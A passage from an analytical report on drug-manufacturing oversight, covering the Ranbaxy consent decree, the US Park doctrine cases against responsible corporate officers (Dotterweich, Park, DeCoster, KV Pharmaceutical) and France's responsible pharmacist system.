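The decree also requires Ranbaxy to hire two kinds of independent expert at its own expense. A data integrity expert audits past applications, and a GMP expert inspects the factories and must certify them before they can resume production for the United States. Neither may have personal or financial ties to the defendants beyond the consulting contract.

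That contract must require the expert to tell the FDA within 15 days about any dispute with the company over the work, and to meet the agency without the company present if the agency asks. The experts can also request such a meeting. The data expert sends audit reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, so Ranbaxy could not withhold them from the agency as it had its consultants' findings in 2003 and 2005. If Ranbaxy replaces an expert, it must give the FDA its reasons within ten days.

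The company still chooses and pays the experts, who may hesitate to be harsh if they hope for more work from the industry. But a disagreement has more serious consequences for the company when the experts have a contractual duty to report it.

### Three defendants, and what a breach costs

The decree binds three executives by name. Dale Adkisson, the head of global quality, joined in January 2010, and Arun Sawhney became managing director that August. The decree states that both took their posts after the alleged conduct. It does not say this about the third executive, Venkatachalam Krishnan, the regional director for the Americas.

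Naming Adkisson and Sawhney makes sense as a way to get the repairs done, because they had the power to do them. Naming them did not punish anyone for the earlier fraud. Each man's obligations end when he leaves the company, though he remains responsible for what he did or failed to do under the decree while he was there. If managers were found to have knowingly directed or condoned false data, the company had to remove them from authority over FDA matters within 30 days and give the agency their names.

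If the company breaks the law or the decree at a covered factory, it owes $15,000 for each day and another $15,000 for each violation, so two violations lasting two days cost $60,000. It also owes twice the retail value of any unlawful drugs it distributes from those factories. Together, these payments cannot exceed $10 million a year. A false statement in an application costs up to $3 million, with a yearly cap of $30 million. These sums are liquidated damages, meaning the parties fix them in advance and the government need not prove its loss. Only the companies pay them, not the three individuals.

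The caps are low compared with $600 million from one drug in six months, and losing exclusivity would cost Ranbaxy more. The company gave up any claim to the 180 days of exclusivity for three pending drugs when the decree took effect. It also forfeits the claim for any later application that contains a false statement, so lying in order to file first would not secure exclusivity.

In addition to the payments, violators risk being held in contempt of court, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* gives as the consequence of disobeying the decree. Courts can punish contempt with fines and can jail individuals. Contempt can apply to the three defendants and to any other employee who knows of the decree and defies it. The prosecutor would have to prove a breach of the order, which is simpler than proving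 who faked a test years earlier.

### Certifying data and certifying batches

Like a Qualified Person, the Chief Data Reliability Officer is an individual who signs a certificate and can refuse to do so. But the officer certifies the data in an application to sell a drug, and has no role in releasing batches made after approval.

The FDA came closer to the European model in 2023, at a factory in Mohali. By then the decree bound Sun Pharmaceutical Industries, which had completed its merger with Ranbaxy in 2015. In its *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023), the FDA ordered Sun to hire an independent expert to watch the manufacture and testing of all US-bound drugs there. The expert had to certify each batch, a responsible employee had to review the records and also sign, and the FDA had to receive the certificate before the batch was released.

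| | Chief Data Reliability Officer | Independent expert at Mohali | Qualified Person in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Data in each application | Each batch for the US | Each batch for the EU |
| Qualifications | None specified | Suitable training and experience, no other ties to the company | Degree and experience set by law |
| Contact with the regulator | Reports certain recommendations within five days | Sends each certificate, reports disputes, can meet the FDA alone | Keeps a register for inspectors |
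| If the company replaces them | No explanation required | Company must give reasons within ten days | Company must notify the authority at once if the change is unexpected |
| Duration | While the decree lasts | At least twelve months | Permanent |

The Mohali arrangement is stricter than ordinary European certification. A QP can rely on other people's records, but the Mohali expert must be present, which would make it much easier to catch supervisors who sign for days they were absent. The arrangement is also stricter than what the FDA asked of Intas, whose reviewers could certify exempted batches after release. If a Mohali batch produces an out-of-specification result and Sun still wants to ship it, the FDA must receive the investigation and the expert's review.

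The FDA imposed this close, expensive supervision on a single factory after a bad inspection, whereas the European requirement covers every manufacturer from the start, including those no regulator has reason to suspect.

### Mohali and Toansa after the decree

The new posts did not prevent further trouble. The FDA inspected Mohali twice in late 2012 and brought it under the decree in September 2013, stopping production there for the US market. Between 5 and 11 January 2014, inspectors visited Toansa, which, according to Business Standard, made nearly 70 percent of the active ingredients that Ranbaxy used. They found that laboratory staff had retested failing material until they got acceptable results, had not reported the failures, and had overwritten electronic files of raw data.

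On 23 January, twelve days after the inspection ended, the FDA added Toansa to the decree. BioPharm International reported that Ranbaxy could no longer distribute drugs in the United States that contained ingredients from the plant. At Intas, six months passed between the end of the inspection and the import alert. The looming cisplatin shortage explains some of the difference, and the FDA had taken nine months to act on Mohali, so a decree allows the agency to act quickly but doesn't guarantee that it will.

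The decree's design left a gap at Toansa. The Office of Data Reliability had to audit applications with data from the plant, but the individual in charge of quality under paragraph VIII had authority only over the covered factories, which did not include Toansa until the FDA added it. The plant's ordinary quality staff still ran routine ingredient tests, and they were retesting until they got a pass.

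Mohali resumed production in March 2017. The August 2022 inspection that led to the batch-certification order showed that employees were using the reporting channel a decade after the decree, but that it had led to a narrow inquiry. In January 2020 the Chief Data Reliability Officer had received a report of two backdating incidents, and had interviewed the accused employees, assessed the effect on the medicine and arranged training. More than two years later, the FDA found this inadequate because the company had not interviewed several quality reviewers or worked out how far the backdating went. The company had also not thoroughly investigated a second report, of a similar incident from the same period.

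The same inspection also produced some evidence that the company's controls worked. Between January 2020 and July 2022, the Mohali plant rejected 17 batches of ranolazine, a heart medicine, because the tablets did not dissolve properly. The FDA objected that Sun kept making the tablets with a process that repeatedly failed.

Sun had already paused production for the United States in late April 2023, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA orders Sun to hire manufacturing consultant for troubled plant*. By then the decree was more than eleven years old, and the FDA's list of actions does not record its end.

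### Ranbaxy's medicines in Europe

Kumar's slides also stated that, in Europe, Ranbaxy had used ingredients from unapproved sources, invented shelf-life data and tested different formulations from the ones it sold. A QP checks a batch against its marketing authorisation, but neither that check nor the import retest could reveal that nobody had done the stability study behind an expiry date.

European regulators took a milder view of the factories than the FDA. British and Australian inspectors found Paonta Sahib compliant in 2006, the year the FDA found discarded data there, and inspected it again in October 2008, a month after the US import alert. Both countries then issued GMP certificates, and the British one also covered applications in the rest of the EU, according to a company announcement carried by Bioprocess Online, *Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib Plant Receives MHRA, UK And TGA, Australia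 Approvals* (2009). After the guilty plea, the British regulator still said it had "no evidence" of quality failures, RAPS reported. The FDA's own inspection in 2004 had found no problems, which suggests that its later findings owed more to Thakur's information than to any difference in the inspectors' skill.

After the FDA acted against Ranbaxy's Toansa plant, European authorities suspended the plant's GMP certificate in January 2014 and asked Ranbaxy and the companies that held the affected marketing authorisations for information. Inspectors from Germany, Ireland, the UK, Switzerland and Australia then inspected the plant unannounced. They found deficiencies but no evidence that medicines with Toansa ingredients were of unacceptable quality, and every sample tested met its specification. The authorities decided to reinstate the certificate that June, according to the European Medicines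 Agency's *Ranbaxy, Toansa assessment concluded* (2014).

The FDA and the European authorities were partly answering different questions. A laboratory that discards failing results breaks US law whatever its tablets contain, while the European authorities were assessing the risk to patients. The good samples are real evidence about that risk, but they cannot show how many failures the laboratory had hidden.

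Europe did act alone later that year, after a German inspection of Dewas found faults in the cleanrooms and equipment sterilisation. The EU banned imports of the injectable antibiotics made there, without a recall, and found the rest of the site compliant, according to FDAnews' *Ranbaxy's Injectable Antibiotic Drug Banned From EU*. Ranbaxy said it had already stopped making the antibiotics.

Much less is known about what the importers' QPs did. Toansa supplied ingredients for four medicines authorised across the EU, including two sold under the Teva name, and for several others authorised nationally. QPs had to certify every batch of these medicines. The European Medicines Agency says the FDA's inspection prompted its inquiry and does not mention any QP who had raised a concern. Some QPs may have refused batches or demanded extra tests without this becoming public. But the known warnings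 about Ranbaxy came from an employee in research, a WHO inspection and the FDA.

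## Park and KV Pharmaceutical: prosecuting executives without proof of intent

When Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, no executive pleaded guilty alongside it. To convict a manager of selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, prosecutors have to prove what he knew and intended. In a large company, that evidence often implicates only people several levels below the top. US food and drug law also has a lesser offence that doesn't require proof of knowledge or intent.

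The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibits shipping adulterated or misbranded medicines across state lines. A medicine is misbranded if, for example, its tablets contain more of the drug than the label states. Shipping such a medicine is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, or a felony if done with intent to defraud or mislead. Lawyers usually call the misdemeanour a strict liability offence, meaning that guilt does not depend on intent, knowledge or carelessness.

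The Supreme Court has twice held that an executive who never saw the shipment can be guilty too, though it is less obvious that he should be. The Park doctrine is named after John Park, the defendant in the second case.

### Dotterweich: who counts as responsible

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. The products in the case included digitalis tablets, a heart medicine, according to FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets, misbranding of cascara compound tablets*. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts, two for misbranded drugs and one for an adulterated drug.

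An appeals court threw out the conviction. Under the Act, a seller escapes the penalties if it holds a signed guaranty from its supplier that the goods comply with the law. The judges reasoned that only the business itself would obtain such a guaranty, and that Congress therefore could not have meant to punish employees who had no practical way of getting one.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that a corporation can act only through people, and that everyone responsible for a misdemeanour is equally guilty of it. He argued that if only companies could be guilty, some would treat the fines as a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business", in the words of a congressional committee.

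Frankfurter accepted that the rule could be hard on people who did not know anything was wrong. But he reasoned that someone had to bear the risk of a bad medicine, and that Congress had placed it on those who could at least find out about the conditions in their business rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

He declined to define which employees were responsible enough to be guilty, calling the attempt "too treacherous", and left prosecutors, trial judges and juries to decide case by case.

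Justice Frank Murphy objected for the four dissenters that guilt is personal, and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He also argued that Congress had removed a clause from early drafts of the 1938 Act that made officers liable if they "authorized, ordered, or did" any part of a violation. Frankfurter did not respond to this point, though he discussed the deletion of other wording, from the 1906 food and drug law. His rule is also broader than the removed clause, which would not have covered an officer who merely failed to notice the violation.

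### Park: the warehouse and the earlier letter

Acme Markets was a national food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to Park, its president, about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, which had rodent nests, droppings and gnawed holes among bales of flour. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found similar conditions, including door gaps large enough for rodents and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jello.

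The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned to Baltimore that March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food. The government charged Acme and Park with five counts of holding food in conditions that adulterated it. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial.

Park testified in his defence that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the 1972 letter, he had consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would take corrective action. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive.

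Under cross-examination, Park admitted that he had received the 1970 letter about Philadelphia and that, apart from the divisional head, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. He conceded that the Baltimore findings showed his system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each count, or $250 in all.

An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should have had to find some "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) reversed that decision by six votes to three. Under Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion, the government has a sufficient case for the jury if it shows that:

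1. a violation of the Act occurred;
2. the executive's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent it or to correct it promptly;
3. they failed to do so.

A job title alone is therefore not enough, although the second point is rarely hard to prove for a chief executive. Burger described an executive's main duty as putting measures in place to ensure that violations do not happen, alongside a duty to seek out and correct those that do.

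Delegation failed as a defence because Park had notice, after the first letter about Philadelphia, that he could not count on these subordinates to keep a warehouse clean, and he left the system as it was. Burger did not say that the president of a large company must inspect warehouses himself. He added in a footnote that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent or fix elementary problems in 16 warehouses.

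The Court left executives one defence. The Act "does not require that which is objectively impossible", so a defendant can claim to have been "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. The defendant has to produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was not powerless.

Suppose the head of quality at a medicines factory rejects a weak batch and the chief executive ships it anyway. Under this defence, the head of quality can plausibly claim to have been powerless, but the chief executive cannot. If the head of quality had approved the batch, her legal authority to reject it under section 211.22 would count against her. The doctrine can therefore apply to people in the quality unit as well as to those who put pressure on them.

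Justice Potter Stewart's dissent was narrower than Murphy's. He agreed that an executive could be guilty without knowing of the violation, and he read the majority as requiring negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. He objected that the trial judge had never told the jury that negligence was required. The judge had asked the jurors whether Park was responsible without explaining what the word meant, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to convict Park if they decided that he was guilty. The judge himself was unhappy with the instruction, and had said in court that he disagreed with *Dotterweich* but would follow it.

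In 1948, long before Park's trial, the Senate passed an amendment that would have limited the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it from the final bill.

### Penalties, and how the FDA selects cases

The Act sets a maximum fine of $1,000 for the misdemeanour. The general federal sentencing law raises this to $100,000 when nobody has died, and also allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence. After a first conviction, any further violation of the Act is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, even if the person again intended nothing wrong.

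For many years the FDA seldom referred cases to the Justice Department under this doctrine. In March 2010 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told Senator Charles Grassley that an internal committee had recommended more misdemeanour cases against responsible executives, according to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*. She said the agency had developed criteria for choosing these cases, but it took another eleven months to publish them (Walsh 2011, *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria*).

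The version in FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) tells staff to start with the individual's position, relationship to the violation and authority to prevent or correct it. They should then consider:

- whether the violation harmed the public or could have done so;
- whether it was obvious;
- whether it was part of a pattern of illegal behaviour, or followed warnings that the company ignored;
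- whether it was widespread;
- whether it was serious;
- how good the legal and factual support for the case is;
- whether the prosecution would be a prudent use of the agency's resources.

Staff may also consider whether the executive knew about the violation or took part in it, although a conviction requires neither. The list does not bind the agency, and a case can go forward when some factors are missing.

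Park's case would meet most of these criteria, because there was an earlier warning and the problem was obvious and repeated. An executive whose careful company has one hidden failure could still be legally guilty, but the criteria make a referral unlikely. That protection depends entirely on officials' discretion, which is what worried the dissenters in 1943.

### DeCoster: can a judge send such an executive to prison?

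Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison. The question of whether a judge may jail someone under this doctrine came up in a case involving Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned the company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that a 2010 salmonella outbreak, which officials traced to the company, made about 56,000 Americans ill.

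The company's barns and hens had been testing positive for salmonella since 2006, increasingly often. But before July 2010 it tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, and that sample was negative. No rule yet required it to do more. The DeCosters had hired consultants and taken some precautions, but they did not effectively carry out the measures that had worked at their farms in Maine. In August 2010, inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

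Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies, bribing an agriculture department inspector and selling eggs with false dates, and to the misdemeanour of shipping adulterated eggs. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison. The judge found that they had ignored the test results and created a workplace where employees felt comfortable disregarding the rules, and he wrote that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive".

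In *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but each of the three judges gave a different account of the law.

Judge Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, held that the doctrine punishes an officer's own failure to act, not a subordinate's crime. She found that the DeCosters had been negligent and that three months was a short enough sentence for an offence that did not require a guilty mind. Judge Gruender agreed with the result but read *Park* to require proof of negligence before anyone can be convicted for what a subordinate did. Judge Beam dissented because he thought the Constitution forbids imprisonment without some proof of a guilty mind. He noted that Dotterweich had received only fines of $500 a count and 60 days' probation.

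Two of the three judges therefore saw serious constitutional problems with imprisoning an executive solely for a subordinate's violation. The FDA's manual is stricter, describing the doctrine as requiring no proof of intent "or even negligence". If negligence is required, an executive who had set up a sound quality system and was deceived by staff who hid bad results is innocent. Otherwise, that executive's only defense is to show that prevention was impossible.

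The DeCosters petitioned the Supreme Court to overrule the doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) denied their petition on 22 May without ruling on the arguments, so lower courts can still disagree about negligence.

### Friedman v. Sebelius: exclusion from federal health programmes

After a pharmaceutical executive is convicted, the US health department can exclude them from federal health programmes such as Medicare, which insures older Americans. Exclusion can be more damaging than the sentence, because those programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, and few companies in the industry can therefore employ them.

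In 2007, Purdue Frederick, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a felony because employees had marketed the drug as less addictive than other painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They admitted only that they had the responsibility and authority to prevent the false marketing or correct it promptly. Each received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and together they had to give up about $34.5 million in pay.

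The health department then excluded all three for 20 years. It cut the term to 15 years because they had helped law enforcement combat abuse of the drug, and an appeals board within the department reduced it to 12. The law allows exclusion for a misdemeanour "relating to fraud", and the executives argued that theirs did not qualify because it involved no dishonesty on their part.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). It held that a misdemeanour relates to fraud if the facts behind it do, and the executives' convictions rested on their company's fraud. The executives also objected that strict liability should carry only small penalties, whereas exclusion could end a career. The court replied that exclusion is not a criminal punishment, and that the government may refuse to do business with senior officers who could have stopped a fraud against it but did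 not.

The executives won their challenge to the length of their exclusion. The usual period for such a misdemeanour is three years, and the department had imposed twelve. The precedents it cited all involved felonies, or Medicare frauds for which the offender had gone to prison, and those cases carried a five-year minimum. The court sent the case back because the department had not explained why the Purdue executives should be treated like those offenders.

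The Eighth Circuit approved the prison terms in DeCoster partly because the DeCosters faced no known civil sanctions beyond their sentences. A drug executive in their position could face exclusion, and under the FDA's manual a misdemeanour conviction may also lead to debarment, a ban on working for companies that hold or seek FDA approval for medicines. The executive could therefore argue somewhat more strongly that the total penalty is too severe for a crime without intent, though the Washington court has rejected one version of that argument.

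These bans are the closest US equivalent to suspending a Qualified Person. But the authority overseeing a QP can suspend that person while it is still investigating, whereas the Purdue executives lost access to federal programmes only after a criminal conviction.

### KV Pharmaceutical and the oversized tablets

The Purdue case was about marketing. The case against KV Pharmaceutical, a St. Louis drugmaker, is a better test of what the Park doctrine can do about manufacturing and release, because it involved oversized tablets.

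In May 2008 a pharmacist in California found a morphine tablet that weighed twice as much as it should. A Canadian distributor found another that was about 65 percent too heavy. An oversized morphine tablet contains an overdose, which can stop a patient's breathing. KV had made both tablets on a type of press called the BB2, which it also used for many of its other medicines.

KV told the FDA about the oversized morphine tablets in June and recalled several batches. But it did not tell the FDA that an internal investigation begun in May had found the same fault in other products, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *KV Pharmaceutical Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Two Felonies Regarding Oversized Drugs*. These included propafenone, which treats irregular heartbeats, and dextroamphetamine, which treats attention deficit disorder in children. KV also did not tell the FDA that its presses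 could produce oversized tablets at random, which prosecutors alleged it knew.

Ordinary batch testing is unlikely to catch a fault like this. If one tablet in 100,000 is double the proper weight and the laboratory weighs 100 tablets from a batch, it has about a one in a thousand chance of finding an overweight one. A quality unit could therefore approve such a batch in good faith. Once KV knew about the presses, however, good test results offered little reassurance, and section 211.192 required the company to investigate which other medicines might be affected. KV did investigate, but it withheld its findings from the regulator.

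KV's subsidiary Ethex sold both medicines, and the three-day alert rule also required it to report failing batches already on the market. In March 2010 Ethex pleaded guilty to two felonies for withholding those reports with intent to defraud or mislead, and the court ordered it to pay about $28 million in fines, forfeiture and restitution.

FDA inspectors visited KV several months after the first complaints and found many faults. In March 2009 the Justice Department sued KV, Ethex and several executives to stop the production problems, and that same month a court ordered them to correct them promptly.

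Marc Hermelin had been KV's chairman and chief executive, and an officer of Ethex. In March 2011 he pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours over misbranded morphine tablets that KV shipped in 2007 and 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Drug Company Executive Pleads Guilty in Oversized Drug Tablets Case*, the judge fined him $1 million, ordered him to forfeit another $900,000 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The fine is five times the usual $200,000 maximum for two such misdemeanours, presumably because the court applied the rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss.

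Prosecutors based the charge on Hermelin's authority to prevent and correct violations at both companies, and did not have to prove that he knew about any oversized tablet. This mattered because the 2007 shipments came before the complaints that led to the recall. To prove knowledge for that period, prosecutors would have needed evidence that someone had told him about the presses before the complaints.

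In this case, as in Purdue and Quality Egg, a company pleaded guilty to felonies that involved dishonesty, and its executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that did not.

| Executives | Product | What the company admitted | Sentence for the executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Park | Food in a rodent-infested warehouse | Five counts of adulteration | $250 fine |
| Friedman, Goldenheim and Udell | OxyContin | Felony misbranding | $5,000 fine each, probation, community service, about $34.5 million in lost pay between them |
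| Marc Hermelin | Oversized morphine tablets | Two felonies (the subsidiary Ethex) | $1 million fine, $900,000 forfeiture, 30 days in jail |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | Eggs with salmonella | Two felonies and a misdemeanour | $100,000 fine and three months in prison each |

This kind of plea suits both sides. Prosecutors convict a named individual without having to prove his state of mind, and the executive avoids a felony record and a public trial about what he knew. But the public may never learn how much he knew, or whether he overruled anyone who wanted to stop the product.

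Guilty pleas also leave the limits of the doctrine unclear. Hermelin, the DeCosters and the Purdue executives all gave up their chance to argue before a jury that they had been powerless to prevent the violations, so it is still hard to say how much a chief executive would have to do to succeed with that defence.

### Thirteen prosecutions since 2000

The doctrine is much more prominent in legal commentary than in the courts. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (*Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2022) counted 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives under it since 2000. The 13 executives came from only six companies, or about one company every three or four years. The count excludes food companies such as Quality Egg.

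Of the 13 prosecutions under the doctrine in more than two decades, only Hermelin's was over manufacturing errors, the kind of problem that a quality unit exists to stop. A quality unit mostly deals with failed tests, missing records and contaminated equipment. Intas and Ranbaxy both had serious problems of this kind, but neither case is known to have led to a charge against an executive.

Daval and colleagues want the government to use the doctrine more. They argue that executives who profit from selling medicines should bear the legal risk when the products are unsafe or the company breaks the law. Otherwise the risk falls on patients, or on corporations, which respond less to punishment than people do.

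FDA Law Blog's *No Walk in the Park* (2022), written by lawyers who advise the industry, replied that the article conflated several legal principles. Anyone who personally commits a violation of the Act can be guilty of the strict liability misdemeanour, whether or not they are a responsible corporate officer. Prosecutors need the Park doctrine only for executives who did not take part in the violation.

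The blog is right about the law. Prosecutors can charge a plant manager who ships a bad batch himself without relying on Park, so more people are at legal risk than the article's count of 13 suggests. But this does little to weaken the finding that the government rarely prosecutes senior executives over manufacturing, because they seldom handle batches themselves.

The two groups are also hard to separate in practice. Sgambato and Florence (2018), two defence lawyers, discuss four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, who pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without admitting that they knew of the company's violations or were involved in them. One of the executives was sentenced to nine months in prison. In his DeCoster dissent, Judge Beam treated that sentence as different because the executive had "personally participated" in decisions to go ahead with unauthorised trials on humans.

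The defendants in the best-known cases were thus more to blame than the law requires. Park had received a warning letter, the DeCosters had seen years of positive tests, and Hermelin's company had concealed a fault. Critics fear that the doctrine will send a blameless executive to jail, but none of these cases is an example of that. The cases also suggest that executives have little reason to expect prosecution when their company fails without an obvious scandal, which may limit how well the threat deters them.

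### Magellan Diagnostics: convictions that required intent

When prosecutors do have evidence of dishonesty, they can bring more serious charges. Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company, made devices that measure lead in blood. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and doctors use such tests to decide which children need treatment. A fault in Magellan's devices made some of them give falsely low readings, so a poisoned child could appear safe. The government accused the company's leaders of hiding the fault from customers and the FDA.

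In 2025 prosecutors obtained convictions of former Magellan executives, including the chief executive and the director of quality. The offences required either an intent to defraud or mislead, or a false statement to the government. These were not Park cases, because holding a position of authority was not enough for a conviction.

The conviction of Magellan's quality director is the most relevant to the comparison with Europe. Medical devices have their own quality rules, separate from part 211, but a quality director has a similar role in device and drug companies. The director should have insisted on telling the FDA about a dangerous fault, and she was convicted over its concealment. US law can therefore hold a head of quality personally responsible, even though it does not require her to sign a certificate for each batch. It does so after the product has reached patients, and in this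 case it could do so because prosecutors could show dishonesty.

Magellan also shows the gap that Park is meant to fill. If the evidence of deceit had implicated only the quality director, prosecutors could not have convicted the chief executive of an offence that required intent. Under Park, they could still have charged the chief executive with a misdemeanour based on authority over the product.

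### The retreat since 2025

Federal policy has since moved away from prosecuting crimes that require no proof of intent. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. The order discourages criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offences, and directs agencies to consider civil measures instead. It reserves prosecution mainly for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a rule requires and choose to break it.

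The order also lists factors for agencies to weigh before they refer a case to the Justice Department: the harm or risk, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge or licence the defendant holds, and evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The first three could favour referring a drug executive, since a bad medicine can kill, a batch can be worth millions, and the executive works in a heavily regulated industry. The fourth makes referral harder, because the Park doctrine exists for cases in which nobody can prove what the executive knew.

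In the same year, the Justice Department closed its Consumer Protection Branch, the specialist office for food and drug cases. The branch, then called the Office of Consumer Litigation, had helped prosecute Hermelin and Ethex. The department moved the branch's criminal work to the Fraud Section of its Criminal Division and kept the civil work in the Civil Division. The Fraud Section can bring the same charges, but in its usual cases it has to prove deliberate deception. Its prosecutors may be less inclined to spend time on a misdemeanour that does not require such proof.

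The order gave agencies a year to report which of their regulations carry criminal penalties, along with each offence's maximum sentence and required state of mind. The health department, which includes the FDA, issued its report in May 2026. The report may make strict liability offences easier to find and criticise, but it does not repeal them.

Neither the order nor the report changes the law under which Hermelin was convicted. Congress put both the misdemeanour and the rule that a medicine made in breach of GMP is adulterated in the Act, which a president cannot amend by executive order. The order may well discourage a prosecution based on the detailed requirements in part 211, because those are regulations, but the crime of shipping an adulterated medicine is in the statute.

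The doctrine also rests on the Supreme Court's interpretation of that statute. It can change only if the Court overrules *Dotterweich* and *Park* or Congress amends the Act, and neither has done so. The executive order guides officials in choosing cases but, like other such orders, gives defendants no right to have a charge dismissed if the government ignores the order.

A later president could also revoke the order and return to the FDA's older criteria. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to charge a crime, so an executive whose company ships an adulterated batch in December 2026 could face charges until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. The Magellan prosecutions are weak evidence of how the government will enforce the new policy, because it brought those charges in 2023.

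## The European certifier held to account: France's responsible pharmacist and sanctioned Qualified Persons

US prosecutors decide after the event which executive, if any, to hold responsible for a bad medicine. EU law partly settles this in advance by requiring a Qualified Person (QP) to sign for every batch, but the QP can be an ordinary employee or an outside contractor with no place in senior management. France requires more of its version of the QP, the responsible pharmacist (*pharmacien responsable*), who must be one of the people running the company and must tell the medicines agency about certain disagreements with the others.

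### The responsible pharmacist's rank and duties

Article L.5124-2 of France's public health code, the *Code de la santé publique*, requires a pharmaceutical company to be owned by a pharmacist or to have one in its top management, according to the copy on the legal website French Business Law. A delegated pharmacist oversees each site under the responsible pharmacist's authority.

Article R.5124-34 lists the posts that a responsible pharmacist can hold. In most public limited companies the responsible pharmacist is the chief executive or a deputy chief executive, according to French Business Law. In other kinds of company it is the president or a managing partner, and the articles of association must leave the pharmacist free to carry out the whole role. A multinational can presumably meet the rule by making the pharmacist a deputy chief executive of its French subsidiary, who may rank well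 below the people who set the group's sales targets.

French Business Law's *Article R5124-36 of the French Public Health Code* lists ten duties of the responsible pharmacist. The pharmacist organises and supervises manufacturing, advertising, safety monitoring, distribution and the withdrawal of batches, and signs the company's applications for marketing authorisations. The company needs the responsible pharmacist's approval to hire subordinate pharmacists and must consult the responsible pharmacist before dismissing any of them. The responsible pharmacist also takes part in board discussions that could affect any of this work.

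Under the same article, if a management or supervisory body disagrees with the responsible pharmacist about how to apply a public-health rule, the pharmacist must inform the head of the national medicines agency. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the agency must do next. The pharmacist can already stop the batch by withholding the signature, so the article doesn't need to provide that power. Reporting the disagreement means the regulator can learn of it while the medicine is still in the warehouse.

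Ranbaxy's head of research resigned in 2004 after the board did nothing about his findings, and no regulator knew. A responsible pharmacist in the same position at a French company would have had to tell the agency. The consent decree later created a similar duty, but only at Ranbaxy and only for certain recommendations.

| | QP under the EU directive | Responsible pharmacist in France |
|---|---|---|
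| Profession | Pharmacist, doctor, chemist, biologist and some others | Pharmacist |
| Position | Employee, contractor or the authorisation holder | Chief executive, deputy chief executive or equivalent |
| Scope | Certifying batches | All pharmaceutical operations, including advertising and recalls |
| Disagreement with management | No duty to tell the authority | Must inform the medicines agency |

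French law gives the pharmacist limited help if the company ends the appointment or lets it lapse. The pharmacist can ask the Ordre national des pharmaciens, the pharmacists' professional body, for an opinion on whether they failed in their public-health duties. The Order hears both sides before giving it (French Business Law, *Article R5124-37*). A favourable opinion could help in a lawsuit or a job search, but it does not restore the post. The company has a month to tell the agency who the new responsible pharmacist is (French Business Law, *Article R5124-35*).

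Italy supervises QP replacements more closely, although its QPs need not be corporate officers. A new QP normally needs formal authorisation from the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, before starting work. In an emergency the new QP can start at once, but the company must promptly explain and document the reasons. A manager who wants to replace a stubborn QP with a pliant one therefore has to give some reason in writing.

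A certifier who breaks the rules can face several kinds of liability at once. For example, a pharmacist who breaches good practice and harms someone may have to answer to a disciplinary chamber, a civil court and a criminal court, according to the Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Responsabilité du pharmacien*. In France, Article L.5124-2 makes the responsible pharmacist personally responsible for following the rules, and the company can be jointly liable. In other countries, the kinds of liability a certifier faces depend on national law. The UK kept the QP after leaving the EU, and *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* make that person "responsible for securing" that each batch complies.

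### Vepeside: a cancer drug with new expiry dates

Vepeside is a hospital drug given by infusion for lymphomas and other cancers. In 2000 a small French manufacturer took it over from another company, along with 26,473 boxes of stock. The boxes came from three batches with expiry dates in December 2001 and January 2002, and most were still unsold when they expired.

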